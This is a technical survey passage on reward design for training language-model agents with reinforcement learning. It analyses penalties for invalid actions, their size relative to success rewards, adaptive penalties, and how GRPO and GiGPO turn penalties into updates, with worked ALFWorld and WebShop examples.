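The method would be harder to use in a household task such as ALFWorld. Stockfish can score every legal move without anyone playing it, so the software can identify which move to wait for. ALFWorld lists the admissible commands but doesn't score them. A designer could use a rule-based expert's next command as the target, but would still need a way to score the others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks without a reliable evaluator would need an approximate one.

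### Why an infinite penalty isn't a mask

Zhang and colleagues state that as the penalty approaches infinity, the optimal policy gives disallowed actions a probability of zero, which is equivalent to a hard mask. This is true of the optimal policy, since even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs any possible gain, but it doesn't describe how the model behaves before it reaches that policy.

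A mask blocks disallowed moves from the first attempt, while a penalty takes effect only after a mistake. An untrained model therefore makes just as many mistakes under a penalty of 1,000 as under a penalty of 1. Even after training with a penalty, some chance of a disallowed move always remains, because the softmax function gives every token with a finite logit a probability above zero.

A larger penalty doesn't make GRPO discourage the mistake much more strongly, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which grows with the penalty. The table repeats round 2 of the king example with a penalty of 1,000.

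| Move | Advantage with a penalty of 1 | Advantage with a penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| `e1f2`, the best move | +1.15 | +0.379 |
| `e1f1`, a poor move | +0.23 | +0.378 |
| `e1e2`, not allowed | −2.52 | −2.65 |

The push against the disallowed move grows by only 5%, while the difference between the best move and the poor one almost disappears. The model would learn to stay on the list but learn almost nothing about which listed move to choose. An infinite penalty would make the calculation impossible, because the mean and the standard deviation would both be infinite.

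In the worst case, all eight replies in a group break the rule. They all receive the same reward, so none is better or worse than average, and the model learns nothing from the group, however large the penalty. A mask would have produced eight allowed moves to compare.

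## Setting the size of the penalty

A designer who penalises invalid actions instead of masking them has to choose the size of the penalty. In the settings compared below, the penalty for one invalid action ranges from 0.1% to 10% of the reward for success. Its size rarely affects which behaviour earns the most total reward, but it can affect whether an agent ever learns that behaviour.

### Why the best policy usually stays the best

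Suppose that an episode earns a success reward $R$ if the agent completes the task, and loses $c$ for each invalid action. A policy $\pi$ that succeeds with probability $p_\pi$ and makes $k_\pi$ invalid actions per episode on average then has an expected return of

$$J_c(\pi) = p_\pi R - c\,k_\pi$$

With a success reward of $R = 10$ and a penalty of $c = 0.1$ per invalid action, a policy that succeeds half the time and takes four invalid actions per episode has an average return of $5 - 0.4 = 4.6$.

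Now suppose that some policy $\pi^*$ succeeds at least as often as any other and never acts invalidly. For every policy $\pi$ and every positive $c$,

$$J_c(\pi) = p_\pi R - c\,k_\pi \;\le\; p_\pi R \;\le\; p_{\pi^*} R = J_c(\pi^*)$$

No policy succeeds more often than $\pi^*$, and $\pi^*$ never incurs a penalty. Since penalties can only lower a policy's return, $\pi^*$ is optimal at both $c = 0.01$ and $c = 1{,}000$.

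A penalty lowers the return of policies that make more mistakes, even if they succeed just as often as others. More importantly, it changes how the agent learns. An agent that never succeeds would otherwise earn 0 on every attempt, so the rewards would give training no basis for favoring one attempt over another. The penalty makes attempts with fewer mistakes score higher.

A policy like $\pi^*$ exists in many text environments. In ALFWorld, a failed command leaves the room unchanged and uses up a step. Removing the failed commands from a policy therefore gives a new policy that makes the same changes to the room in fewer steps, so it succeeds at least as often. This works only if the agent can tell beforehand that a command will fail, as it can when the prompt lists the admissible commands.

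The proof covers only the best policy, which real agents don't reach. Suppose one policy succeeds 60% of the time with 15 invalid actions per episode, and another succeeds 55% of the time with none. At $c = 0.01$, the first policy's average return is 5.85 and the second's is 5.5. At $c = 0.1$, the first drops to 4.5 while the second stays at 5.5, so the larger penalty favours the policy that completes fewer tasks.

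### When a failed action is worth its price

The proof also does not hold when a failed action reveals something useful. Suppose an agent has to fetch a report from one of two folders and has time to open only one. If it guesses, it succeeds half the time. It can also request the report without naming a folder. That request is invalid, but the error message includes the name of the right folder.

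With $R = 10$, guessing earns 5 on average and the invalid request earns $10 - c$. The request is therefore better when $c$ is below 5, and a larger penalty makes the agent guess. In general, a failed action is worth taking if it raises the chance of success by more than $c/R$. With $R = 10$ and $c = 0.1$, this threshold is one percentage point, so the penalty rules out very few useful mistakes.

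Error messages carry this kind of information in some real systems. *Agentic-TTT* (Lu and Kankanhalli, 2026) trained an agent to manage test-time training, the updating of a model's weights while the model is in use. For each question, the agent decides whether to answer with the original model, load a "skill" (a small set of add-on weights) it made earlier, or train a new one. If it makes an impossible request, such as loading a skill that doesn't exist, the software returns an error message and the agent can revise its request.

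In this system, a correct answer adds 1 to the reward and each rejected action subtracts 0.075. A rejected action therefore raises the expected reward only if its error message increases the chance of a correct answer by more than 7.5 percentage points. It also uses one of the agent's six turns. A designer who wants agents to learn from error messages should keep the penalty small, or put the same information in the prompt so that agents have it without first making an error.

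### When doing nothing pays better

Early in training, an agent rarely succeeds and makes many mistakes. If it can repeat a harmless valid action, such as `look` in ALFWorld, it earns exactly 0. Trying the task earns more than that only if

$$pR > ck$$

where $p$ is the chance of success and $k$ is the expected number of invalid actions in an attempt. The break-even chance of success is $ck/R$. The table shows it for a success reward of 10 and 20 invalid actions per attempt.

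| Penalty $c$ | Expected loss per attempt | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 20 | Unreachable |

At a penalty of 1, even an agent certain to succeed would lose 10 points overall, because it gains 10 and pays 20.

Twenty invalid actions is a realistic number. In *RewardFlow*, 41% of the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B's actions in ALFWorld were invalid, or about 20 in a 50-step episode. The same model solves about 4.1% of the tasks before training, a figure that *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes from Feng and colleagues. With a reward of 10 and a penalty of 0.1, an attempt therefore brings an average reward of about 0.4 and penalties of about 2. The agent would score higher by repeating a valid action such as `look` for all 50 steps, which would bring no reward and no penalty.

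Chen and colleagues still trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model successfully with these values. They used a version of PPO that gives separate credit to whole replies and to individual tokens, and the model reached 91.9% in familiar rooms.

The calculation is too pessimistic for two reasons. It compares trying with idling, but a policy gradient compares only the attempts the model makes, and a model asked to heat an egg is unlikely to spend the whole episode looking around. The calculation also holds $k$ fixed, but an agent with a list of admissible commands can make fewer mistakes while still trying, by copying from the list. In *RewardFlow*, invalid actions had almost disappeared after 50 training steps. Once an agent makes only two invalid actions per attempt, the break-even chance at a penalty of 0.1 is 2%, below the 4.1% it started with.

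The danger is greater when an agent can reduce its mistakes only by giving up on the task. In the strategy game from the section on masking, penalised agents on the largest map learned to avoid choosing invalid units but gathered almost nothing.

An agent's average return can differ greatly from its success rate, as in the card game Points24, where the agent builds a formula from four cards. In *GTR-Turbo*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared several agents on this game, including their own, which learns from a merged copy of its earlier versions.

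| Agent | Success rate | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Small conventional network | 0% | −1.12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after fine-tuning on examples | 22.0% | −3.2 |
| Agent trained with PPO on the game's rewards alone | 3.5% | −13.3 |
| GTR, with corrections from GPT-4o | 44.5% | 0.53 |
| GTR-Turbo, best version | 53.5% | 2.39 |

The network that never solved the game had a higher return than the fine-tuned model, which solved it 22% of the time. If Wei and colleagues kept the game's original rewards of 10 for a correct formula and −1 for each illegal action or wrong answer, the fine-tuned model gained an average of 2.2 points per episode from correct formulas and lost 5.4 to penalties. An agent that immediately submits an empty formula loses only 1 point per episode. With the same number of penalties, the fine-tuned model would have to succeed more than 44% of the time to beat that agent.

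Nevertheless, the agent trained with PPO alone did not settle on the safe option, and it ended with a lower success rate and a far lower return than the fine-tuned model. Wei and colleagues link such failures to "thought collapse", in which an agent's reasoning becomes incomplete, inconsistent and repetitive. A large total penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that a language model will learn to avoid it, even when that is easy. However, these results don't isolate the penalty's effect, because all the trained agents played the same game and differed in the guidance they received.

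Designers sometimes penalize every step so that an idle agent also loses reward. Chen and colleagues did this in one version of Sokoban, where each step carries a penalty of 0.1 and an episode lasts at most 15 steps. An agent that idles for the whole episode loses 1.5, but so does an agent that tries and fails until time runs out. The step penalty therefore favors trying over idling only when success ends the episode early.

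Rewards for partial progress help more, because an agent can earn them before it completes the task. If an attempt earns $g$ in progress rewards on average, its expected total reward is positive when $pR + g > ck$. With $k = 20$, $c = 0.1$ and $R = 10$, setting $g = 1$ lowers the break-even chance of success from 20% to 10%.

### Published settings

The table compares the penalty for one invalid action with the reward for success. The last column shows the total penalty an agent would receive if every step were invalid, as a share of the success reward.

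| Work | Task | Success reward | Penalty | Ratio | Step limit | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | ALFWorld | 10 | 0.1 | 1% | 50 | 50% |
| Feng and colleagues | WebShop | 10 | 0.1 | 1% | 15 | 15% |
| Feng and colleagues | Questions with a search engine | 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 4 | 4% |
| Chen and colleagues | ALFWorld | 10 | 0.1 | 1% | 50 | 50% |
| Chen and colleagues | WebShop, Sokoban | 10 | 0.1 | 1% | 15 | 15% |
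| Chen and colleagues | ScienceWorld | 10 | 0.01, for format | 0.1% | 50 | 5% |
| Lu and Kankanhalli | Managing test-time training | 1 | 0.075 | 7.5% | 6 | 30%, because of a cap |

A ratio of 1% is common, but its effect varies widely between tasks. Penalties can take away half the value of a success in ALFWorld, but only 4% in the search task. Copying the ratio from a short task to a long one makes the total penalty much larger. The break-even formula suggests choosing $c$ based on how many mistakes an agent is likely to make in a whole episode.

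The agreement on 1% is weak evidence that it is a good choice. Chen and colleagues say they inherited the penalty in their Sokoban runs, and Feng and colleagues report no comparison with other values. When Feng and colleagues moved to the search task, they divided both the reward and the penalty by ten, so the break-even chance for a given number of mistakes stayed the same.

Lu and Kankanhalli use a larger penalty but cap the total. Their formula adds 0.5 for each rejected action, stops at 2.0, and multiplies the result by 0.15, so the penalty reaches its maximum of 0.30 at the fourth rejected action. They kept the penalty small and capped it so that it wouldn't outweigh the value of correct answers or discourage the agent from using test-time training at all. With the cap, penalties alone can't push the break-even chance above 30%. The drawback is that rejected actions after the fourth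 add no penalty, but this matters little with only six turns.

#### A reward with many parts

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From History to State*, use a much larger penalty, but it is one of many rewards and penalties. They train a small set of add-on weights for each kind of recurring task, such as heating things or shopping. A program called a tracker records the agent's progress, such as whether it is holding the right object, and the training code uses this record to calculate rewards. The language model GPT-5.5 drafted the rules, but ordinary code applies them during training.

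In ALFWorld, completing the task earns 3 and an invalid action costs 0.3, a ratio of 10%. Thirty invalid actions, the most that fit in an episode, would cost three times as much as success earns. Some of the other items are:

| Event in ALFWorld | Reward |
|---|---|
| Moving on to the next subgoal | +1.0 |
| Placing the object correctly | +0.5 |
| Reaching the destination | +0.2 |
| Opening a new container where the object might be | +0.05 |
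| Any step | −0.01 |
| Returning to a place already visited | −0.1 |
| An action with no effect, if no list of admissible actions is available | −0.2 |
| An invalid action | −0.3 |
| Going to the wrong copy of the destination | −0.3 |

The progress rewards make the penalty milder than the ratio suggests. In a task that involves placing an object, the tracker moves from finding the object to taking it, reaching the destination, placing the object, and finishing. The rewards for these four transitions, plus those for arrival, placement and success, add up to about 7.7. The penalty for one invalid action is about 4% of that. An agent that finds and picks up the object but then fails has earned 2 points, slightly more than the total penalty for six invalid actions.

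The agents also make few mistakes by the time reinforcement learning starts. Xie and colleagues first train them on expert actions, after which the 8-billion-parameter agent solves about 62% of ALFWorld tasks. Reinforcement learning raises this to 83.6% in familiar rooms and 89.6% in unfamiliar ones. Training on expert actions first can make a penalty harmless even if it might overwhelm an untrained agent.

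These rules also penalize the idle strategy more. An agent that typed `look` for all 30 steps could lose about 6 points, because each repeated action that makes no progress carries a 0.2-point penalty.

For WebShop, the published list contains no penalty for invalid actions. Its penalties are for bad choices, such as 0.25 for buying a product before selecting all the required options. Training with only the final reward lowered success from 76.8% to 72.2%, but that run removed the progress rewards, the penalties for bad choices and the step penalty together. Removing any one of these groups also lowered success. The experiment supports detailed rewards in general, but it doesn't show how large a penalty for invalid actions should be.

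### Training with and without a penalty

Lu and Kankanhalli are among the few who trained the same language-model agent with and without a penalty.

Their agent is built on Qwen2.5-7B. It first learns the format and the basic decisions from its own replies to prompts with hints, keeping only the replies that chose the right action. GRPO-style training then rewards it for correct answers beyond those of the original model, and subtracts the penalty and an amount for the computation used. A rejected action doesn't end the attempt or change anything else. Without a penalty, an attempt with three rejected actions can therefore earn as much as one with none, unless the agent runs out of turns, in which case the original model answers and the agent gains nothing.

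Suppose eight attempts at a question all produce the correct answer using the same amount of computation, but four of them include two rejected actions each. Without the penalty, all eight earn the same reward and the agent learns nothing from the group. With it, the four attempts without rejected actions earn 0.15 more than the rest. Lu and Kankanhalli calculate the advantage by subtracting the group's average reward, so those four get +0.075 and the four with rejected actions get −0.075.

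Three agents trained with the penalty and three trained without it were each tested on 176 questions in eight areas, including mathematics, coding and medicine. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across the three runs with the penalty and the three without it.

| Penalty weight | Share of correct answers | Attempts that used all six turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.467 ± 0.027 | 21.20% ± 0.59 |
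| 0.15 | 0.510 ± 0.012 | 13.33% ± 2.07 |

The fall in exhausted budgets is about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise in correct answers, seven or eight questions out of 176, is less certain. It is about two and a half times its standard error, which isn't conclusive with three runs on each side. The two results are consistent, though, since an agent that wastes fewer turns has more left for useful actions.

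A change to the earlier stage of training brought a gain of about the same size. When the agent learned from its own hinted replies, Lu and Kankanhalli gave the tokens of each action four times as much weight as the tokens of the reasoning. Compared with equal weights, this raised the final share of correct answers from 0.464 to 0.510 and cut the share of actions with a faulty format from 4.08% to 1.72%. A designer can therefore prevent many invalid actions before reinforcement learning begins, leaving fewer to penalize.

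Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARLArena*, tested a penalty for format errors while looking for a stable way to train agents. They used GRPO on ALFWorld with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and added one measure at a time:

| Measure added | Change in success rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Imitating the model's own successful attempts | +20.71 |
| Penalty for format errors | +7.34 |
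| Penalty for moving too far from the original model | +18.10 |

The format penalty has a coefficient of 0.1 and applies when a reply lacks the required tags, nests them wrongly or has text outside them. It doesn't apply to inadmissible actions, which are well-formatted commands that the environment can't carry out, so the gain of 7.34 points is evidence only about malformed outputs.

The gain might also have been different if the penalty had been the first or last measure added. The model had already learned much of the format by imitation before then, which probably left less for the penalty to correct. Wang and colleagues give no spread across runs for this comparison, so readers can't judge how much of the gain is chance. They also don't state the success reward, so the coefficient of 0.1 can't be converted into a ratio like those in the table of settings.

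Wang and colleagues also suggest that the penalty might help early in training, when every attempt in a group may fail because of format errors. The penalty then provides most of the information about what to improve. Some training methods discard groups in which every attempt fails and sample new ones. When they added this filter to GRPO, formatting became less stable and success on ALFWorld fell from 62.4% to 49.6%.

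Given their other results, losing the information from the format penalty may not explain all of the drop with GRPO. The filter also reduced the success rate of Feng and colleagues' method on ALFWorld from 81.1% to 60.6%. Formatting remained stable in that run, so the lost information can't explain that drop.

Both tests compare a penalty with no penalty, so they support using a small one but don't show whether a penalty half or twice as large would have worked better. Huang and Ontañón compared several sizes, but their agents weren't language models. Dupty and colleagues compared weights for a language-model agent, but their penalty was for repeated observations, which a later section covers.

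### Letting the penalty change during training

The right price for a mistake may change as the agent improves. A simple schedule starts with a low penalty and raises it over a fixed number of updates:

$$c_t = c_{\max}\,\min\left(1, \frac{t}{T}\right)$$

where $t$ is the current update, $T$ is the length of the increase, and $c_{\max}$ is the final penalty. The break-even formula suggests a starting point. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model that solves 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks and makes about 20 invalid actions per attempt, trying beats idling as long as $c$ is below $0.41/20$, or about 0.02. The penalty could start there and rise to 0.1 as the mistakes become rarer. The drawback is that the designer has to guess in advance how quickly the agent will improve.

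An adaptive penalty responds to the agent's behaviour instead. The designer chooses an acceptable number of invalid actions per episode, $d$, and the training code finds a penalty that achieves it. Formally, the problem is to

$$\text{maximise } p_\pi R \quad \text{subject to} \quad k_\pi \le d$$

The standard way to handle such a limit is to give it a price, $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

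$$L(\pi, \lambda) = p_\pi R - \lambda\,(k_\pi - d)$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises $L$ also maximises $p_\pi R - \lambda k_\pi$. This is the original return with $c = \lambda$, so choosing a fixed penalty amounts to guessing the multiplier.

The training code can adjust the guess after each batch of episodes. If $\hat{k}$ is the average number of invalid actions in the batch, the update is

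$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{k} - d)\right)$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of the adjustment. The penalty rises when the agent makes too many mistakes and falls when it makes fewer than the limit allows. The agent then trains on the next batch with the new penalty.

The following example uses a limit of one invalid action per episode, $\eta = 0.01$ and a success reward of 10. The numbers of invalid actions are made up.

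| Batch | Penalty in use | Invalid actions per episode | Break-even chance of success | Next penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 0% | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 12 | 22.8% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 5 | 15.0% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 1 | 3.4% | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.5 | 1.7% | 0.335 |

The limit is easier to choose than a penalty size, because "one invalid action per episode" means the same thing whatever the success reward is. But the method raises the penalty fastest when the agent makes the most invalid actions. In the second batch, trying is worthwhile only if the agent succeeds almost 23% of the time. A smaller $\eta$ avoids this problem. With $\eta = 0.001$, the penalty in the second batch would be 0.019 and the break-even success rate about 2.3%. A designer could also set a maximum for $\lambda$.

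If the limit $d$ is zero, $\hat{k} - d$ can never be negative, so every mistake raises the penalty and nothing lowers it. Because language models choose tokens at random, they keep making occasional mistakes during training, and the penalty would keep growing even for an agent that almost always acts validly. The limit should be at least as high as the rate of mistakes the designer is willing to tolerate.

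If an agent can reach the highest success rate without any invalid actions, the limit does not lower that rate, and the optimality proof implies that the multiplier at the solution is zero. Late in training, the penalty therefore drifts down once the agent stays below the limit. If invalid actions then become more common, the penalty rises again, and this cycle can repeat for some time.

The multiplier stays positive when failed actions are useful. In the example with two folders, a limit of 0.5 lets the agent make the invalid request in half of its episodes, so it succeeds 75% of the time and earns 7.5 on average. Raising the limit to 1 would raise the average to 10. Each additional invalid request therefore adds 5 points, and the multiplier settles at 5. With that penalty, the agent earns the same on average whether it makes the request or guesses.

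The language-model agents compared in this section were all trained with fixed penalties. Lu and Kankanhalli keep their penalty weight at 0.15 except in the run without a penalty, and Xie and colleagues use the same rules throughout training. Their results therefore don't show whether an adaptive penalty would work better. An adaptive penalty may also be hard to control with GRPO, which can cancel much of an increase in $\lambda$, as it did with the penalty of 1,000 in the chess example.

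## Turning success scores and penalties into updates

GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards within its group, which can cancel most of the effect of raising a penalty. This division can also give a tiny penalty a large effect. A penalty's effect therefore depends on how the training algorithm combines it with the success reward and distributes the result across the steps of an episode.

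### One score for every step

Suppose eight agents try to heat the egg. One succeeds without a mistake and earns 10. Another succeeds after making the two mistakes from the first section and earns 9.8. The other six fail without incurring any penalties and earn 0. GRPO gives the first agent an advantage of +1.76, the second +1.71, and each of the other six −0.58.

Every step in an episode gets the same advantage, so training reinforces trying to take a nonexistent egg from the fridge 97% as strongly as it reinforces the steps of the flawless episode. It also discourages every sensible step in the six failed episodes. For example, if the agent in one of them picked up the egg but ran out of time on the way to the microwave, training makes picking up the egg less likely.

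Researchers often call this reward miscalibration and blame it for the bad habits of trained agents. In *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) dispute that account, arguing that training's effect on an action depends on the action's average advantage over all attempts, and that harmful actions also appear in failed attempts.

Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake in 30 of 100 attempts. It succeeds 60% of the time without the mistake and 40% of the time with it, so its overall success rate is 54%. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, and advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, each success has an advantage of 0.46 and each failure −0.54. The 30 attempts with the mistake include 12 successes and 18 failures. Their advantages add up to $12 \times 0.46 - 18 \times 0.54 = -4.2$, so on balance training discourages the mistake.

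In general, if the agent makes the mistake with probability $q$ and the mistake lowers the chance of success by $r$, its expected advantage per attempt is

$$qr(q-1)$$

This is negative unless the mistake is harmless ($r = 0$) or the agent always or never makes it. In the example, it is $0.3 \times 0.2 \times (-0.7) = -0.042$, or −4.2 per 100 attempts.

Many invalid actions only waste a step, so $r$ is close to 0 and the success reward barely discourages them. A penalty discourages them even when they don't affect success. With a success reward of $R$ and a penalty of $c$ subtracted from the episode's reward, the expected advantage becomes $-q(1-q)(rR + c)$. With the common values $R = 10$ and $c = 0.1$, the penalty discourages a harmless mistake as strongly as the success reward discourages one that lowers the chance of success by one percentage point.

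The argument assumes that the mistake is equally likely whether an attempt is going well or badly. Some mistakes are more likely when it is going well. For example, an agent can try to heat an egg in the wrong place only if it has already found one. Suppose half of all attempts find the egg, and half of those include this mistake. Attempts that find the egg succeed 70% of the time with the mistake and 80% without it, while attempts that never find it always fail. The overall success rate is 37.5%, so the attempts with the mistake are well above average, and their steps have a positive average advantage.

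Even then, the update favors the right command on average, because that command has a larger advantage than the mistake, and raising the probability of one in a given state lowers the probability of the other. But a group of eight would contain only about two attempts of each kind, so chance can easily give the mistake the larger advantage.

### Why some mistakes survive training

Liu and colleagues found that some repeated, unproductive actions were more common in failed attempts than in successful ones, so GRPO should have discouraged them. But the model's overall confidence in repeating itself did not fall during training, and the share of repetitions that it chose in five out of ten trials rose.

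Their explanation is gradient coupling, meaning that an update for one prompt also changes the model's replies to similar prompts. In ALFWorld, consecutive prompts differ by little more than one new observation, and the commands come from a small set. They trained the model for a single step on one prompt and command, then measured how the probabilities of commands after other prompts changed. The probabilities shifted noticeably, most of all for the command used in training. Rewarding `go to cabinet 1` when the agent is across the room may therefore make the command more likely when the agent is already at cabinet 1, where it is inadmissible.

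Their model has a constant push towards the mistake and an opposing correction of size $rq(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of the mistake and $r$ sets the correction's strength. The correction is largest when the agent makes the mistake half the time. If $r$ is 0.2 and the push is 0.03, a mistake that starts at 10% grows to about 18%, where the push and correction balance. One that starts at 50% falls to the same level. Above about 82%, the correction is too weak, and the mistake grows until the agent always makes it. With a push above 0.05, this would happen from any starting point. In reality, the push fades as the good actions become almost certain, so a mistake can grow for a while and then decline.

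This is another reason to make invalid actions rare before reinforcement learning begins. It is also a reason to penalize them directly, since a larger correction is harder for the push to overcome.

Liu and colleagues instead try to weaken the coupling by training the agent to classify actions as good or bad, so that it represents them differently. They label an action as bad if the agent later returns to the same observation, and use another model, DeepSeek V3, to find additional good actions. They also add the agent's common errors to its prompt. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, these changes raised GRPO's average success rate on ALFWorld from 80.8% to 86.5%, and from 69.7% to 81.5% on types of task not included in training. The gain fits their explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the labels and the list of errors also give the agent information that ordinary GRPO doesn't have.

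### Two groups of eight attempts

All eight agents might fail a hard task, with two taking no invalid actions, two taking one, two taking two and two taking three. With a penalty of 0.1 per invalid action, their rewards would have a mean of −0.15 and a standard deviation of about 0.112.

| Invalid actions | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.34 |
| 1 | −0.1 | +0.45 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.45 |
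| 3 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

A penalty of 0.001 or 1,000 would give exactly the same advantages, because changing the penalty changes the standard deviation in proportion.

If one agent in a group succeeds, seven fail, and none makes an invalid action, the successful agent gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failed agent gets −0.38. If one of the failed agents had made an invalid action, its advantage would be −0.40 and the other failed agents would each get −0.37. That difference of 0.03 compares with 0.89 in the group where every agent failed.

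If the successful agent had made the invalid action instead, the penalty would have had no effect. Its reward would drop to 9.9, but the group would still contain one high reward and seven equal low ones, so the advantages would remain +2.65 and −0.38. If all eight agents fail and only one makes an invalid action, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, so a penalty of 0.1 has as large an effect as a success reward of 10.

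Groups without a success are common early in training. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B solves 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks. If every task were equally hard, it would fail all eight attempts about 72% of the time, and it would do so more often if its successes cluster on easy tasks. So in most groups at this stage, the penalty alone determines which attempts the model learns from.

This can help early in training, as Wang and colleagues suggest for formatting, but it can do harm on tasks that stay hard. In the table, the agents without invalid actions may have typed `look` for the whole episode, and training would reinforce each of those steps with +1.34. The agents with three invalid actions may have come closest to heating the egg. Dividing by the standard deviation can let a small penalty dominate the updates on the hardest tasks, where the agent most needs to learn something else.

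The effect weakens as invalid actions disappear, because eight failures without invalid actions receive equal rewards and provide no learning signal. It returns on easy tasks, where all eight agents succeed and their rewards differ only because of penalties. It does little harm there, because the success with fewer invalid actions is usually the better one.

### Binary success and partial credit

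When failed attempts can earn partial credit, their rewards can differ for reasons other than penalties for mistakes. WebShop's original score can provide partial credit, but Li and colleagues, like Feng and colleagues, train with a binary reward for perfect purchases.

Suppose four agents each make one invalid click and then buy shoes that meet three of the four requirements. Four others browse without an invalid click until they run out of steps. With binary rewards, the buyers get −0.1 and the browsers get 0, so the advantages are −1 for buying and +1 for browsing. With partial credit on the same scale, the buyers get $7.5 - 0.1 = 7.4$, so the advantages are +1 for buying and −1 for browsing.

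A drawback of partial credit is that an agent can score well by settling for a near miss. An agent looking at those shoes can buy them and earn a certain reward of 7.5, or keep searching with a 60% chance of a perfect purchase, worth 10, and a 40% chance of nothing. Searching earns 6 on average, so partial credit favors buying the wrong shoes. With a binary reward, the near miss would earn 0 and the agent would do better to keep searching.

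Average score and success rate can also rank trained agents differently. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of assigning credit on WebShop, all with the binary reward. The agent trained with credit for each token had the highest average score, 84.9, but made perfect purchases only 67.4% of the time. Combining credit for whole replies with credit for tokens produced an agent that scored 83.6 and made perfect purchases 72.8% of the time. Each agent was evaluated only once, so the small difference in score may be due to chance. A designer who cares about exact success should still measure it separately.

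### Charging the episode or the offending step

Training code can subtract a penalty from the reward for the whole episode or only from the reward for the step that broke the rule. Wang and colleagues subtract their format penalty from the final reward, so every step shares it. Chen and colleagues attach the penalty to the last token of the offending reply.

Feng and colleagues' training details give the size of the penalty but not where the code applies it. Their equations add the rewards of all steps into one total for GRPO, which would apply the penalty to the whole episode. But their code, verl-agent, stores each step as a separate training example, so it could also apply the penalty to one step alone.

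The choice matters a great deal in the group where all eight attempts fail. Suppose each attempt lasts 50 steps, so that 12 of the 400 steps are invalid. The table compares a penalty on the whole episode with a penalty on the invalid step, where the code calculates the mean and standard deviation over all 400 steps.

| Step | Whole episode charged | Only the offending step charged |
|---|---|---|
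| Valid, in an attempt with no invalid actions | +1.34 | +0.18 |
| Valid, in an attempt with three | −1.34 | +0.18 |
| Invalid, in an attempt with one | +0.45 | −5.69 |
| Invalid, in an attempt with three | −1.34 | −5.69 |

Penalizing the whole episode reinforces two of the invalid actions, because the episodes that contain them have fewer mistakes than average. It also punishes the valid steps of the agents that made the most mistakes. Penalizing the invalid step itself avoids both problems, and it works even when all eight agents make the same single mistake. Their totals are then equal, so an episode penalty provides no learning signal, while a step penalty gives the invalid action an advantage of −7.

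These large numbers show that applying the penalty more narrowly doesn't solve the problem of scale. As invalid actions become rarer, the algorithm discourages each one more strongly, whatever the size of the penalty. Applying the penalty more narrowly also does little about invalid actions in successful attempts. A step with a reward of 9.9 instead of 10 is still far above average, so training still reinforces it.

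An algorithm with a learned value function can spread a penalty over earlier steps. Chen and colleagues compute each reply's advantage by working backwards from the end of the episode, and pass about 90% of it back to the previous reply. If the value estimates stay the same, a penalty of 0.1 at step 5 lowers the advantage by 0.1 at step 5, 0.09 at step 4 and about 0.08 at step 3, and doesn't affect later steps. Penalizing earlier steps makes sense if an earlier choice, such as walking to the wrong cabinet, helped cause the mistake.

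Another option is to leave the reward alone and correct the advantage. *Group Verification-based Policy Optimization for Interactive Coding Agents* (2026) introduces a method called GVPO that does this for agents that write code, where a syntax error or a crash identifies the faulty step. According to a summary of the paper on the website PaperNotes, a step that runs keeps the advantage $\hat{A}$ of its episode. For a step that fails, the advantage becomes

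$$A = \begin{cases} -b & \text{if } \hat{A} = 0 \\ (1+b)\,\hat{A} & \text{if } \hat{A} < 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \hat{A} > 0 \end{cases}$$

where $b$ is a fixed positive number. Take $b = 0.1$. A faulty step in the only successful attempt of eight gets 0 instead of +2.65, so training no longer reinforces it. In a failed attempt of the same group, a faulty step gets −0.42 instead of −0.38. If every attempt fails and earns the same reward, each faulty step gets −0.1 and all the others get 0. The correction stays small because the code applies it after dividing by the standard deviation.

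### Comparing actions taken from the same state

A correction for faulty steps doesn't help the algorithm distinguish good valid actions from bad ones. Feng and colleagues' Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) does this by comparing actions that different agents took in the same state. It needs no extra attempts, because agents given the same task often pass through the same states.

The algorithm first computes GRPO's usual advantage for each episode, $A^E$. It then searches the eight attempts for identical states and puts all the actions taken from each one into a group. For every action in such a group, it calculates the discounted return from that step to the end of the episode, and subtracts the group's average to get a step advantage, $A^S$. It can also divide by the group's standard deviation. The update uses

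$$A = A^E + \omega A^S$$

where $\omega$ sets the weight of the step advantage. Feng and colleagues set it to 1 without tuning it.

Suppose that three agents reach the same page of search results in WebShop. Agent A clicks a button that isn't there, which costs 0.1 and leaves the page unchanged. It then opens the right product and buys it. Agent B opens the right product and buys it at once. Agent C goes to the next page and never finds the product. With a discount factor of 0.95, the returns from the results page are:

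- **A's invalid click:** $-0.1 + 0.95^2 \times 10 = 8.925$
- **A and B opening the product:** $0.95 \times 10 = 9.5$ each
- **C going to the next page:** 0

With division by the standard deviation, the advantages are as follows.

| Action | Episode | Step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's invalid click | +0.70 | +0.48 | +1.18 |
| A opens the right product | +0.70 | +0.62 | +1.32 |
| B opens the right product | +0.72 | +0.62 | +1.34 |
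| C goes to the next page | −1.41 | −1.73 | −3.14 |

GRPO with a penalty on the whole episode would give both of A's clicks an advantage of +0.70. GiGPO ranks the invalid click lower but still reinforces it, because C did so much worse. Without C, the invalid click's step advantage would be −1.41.

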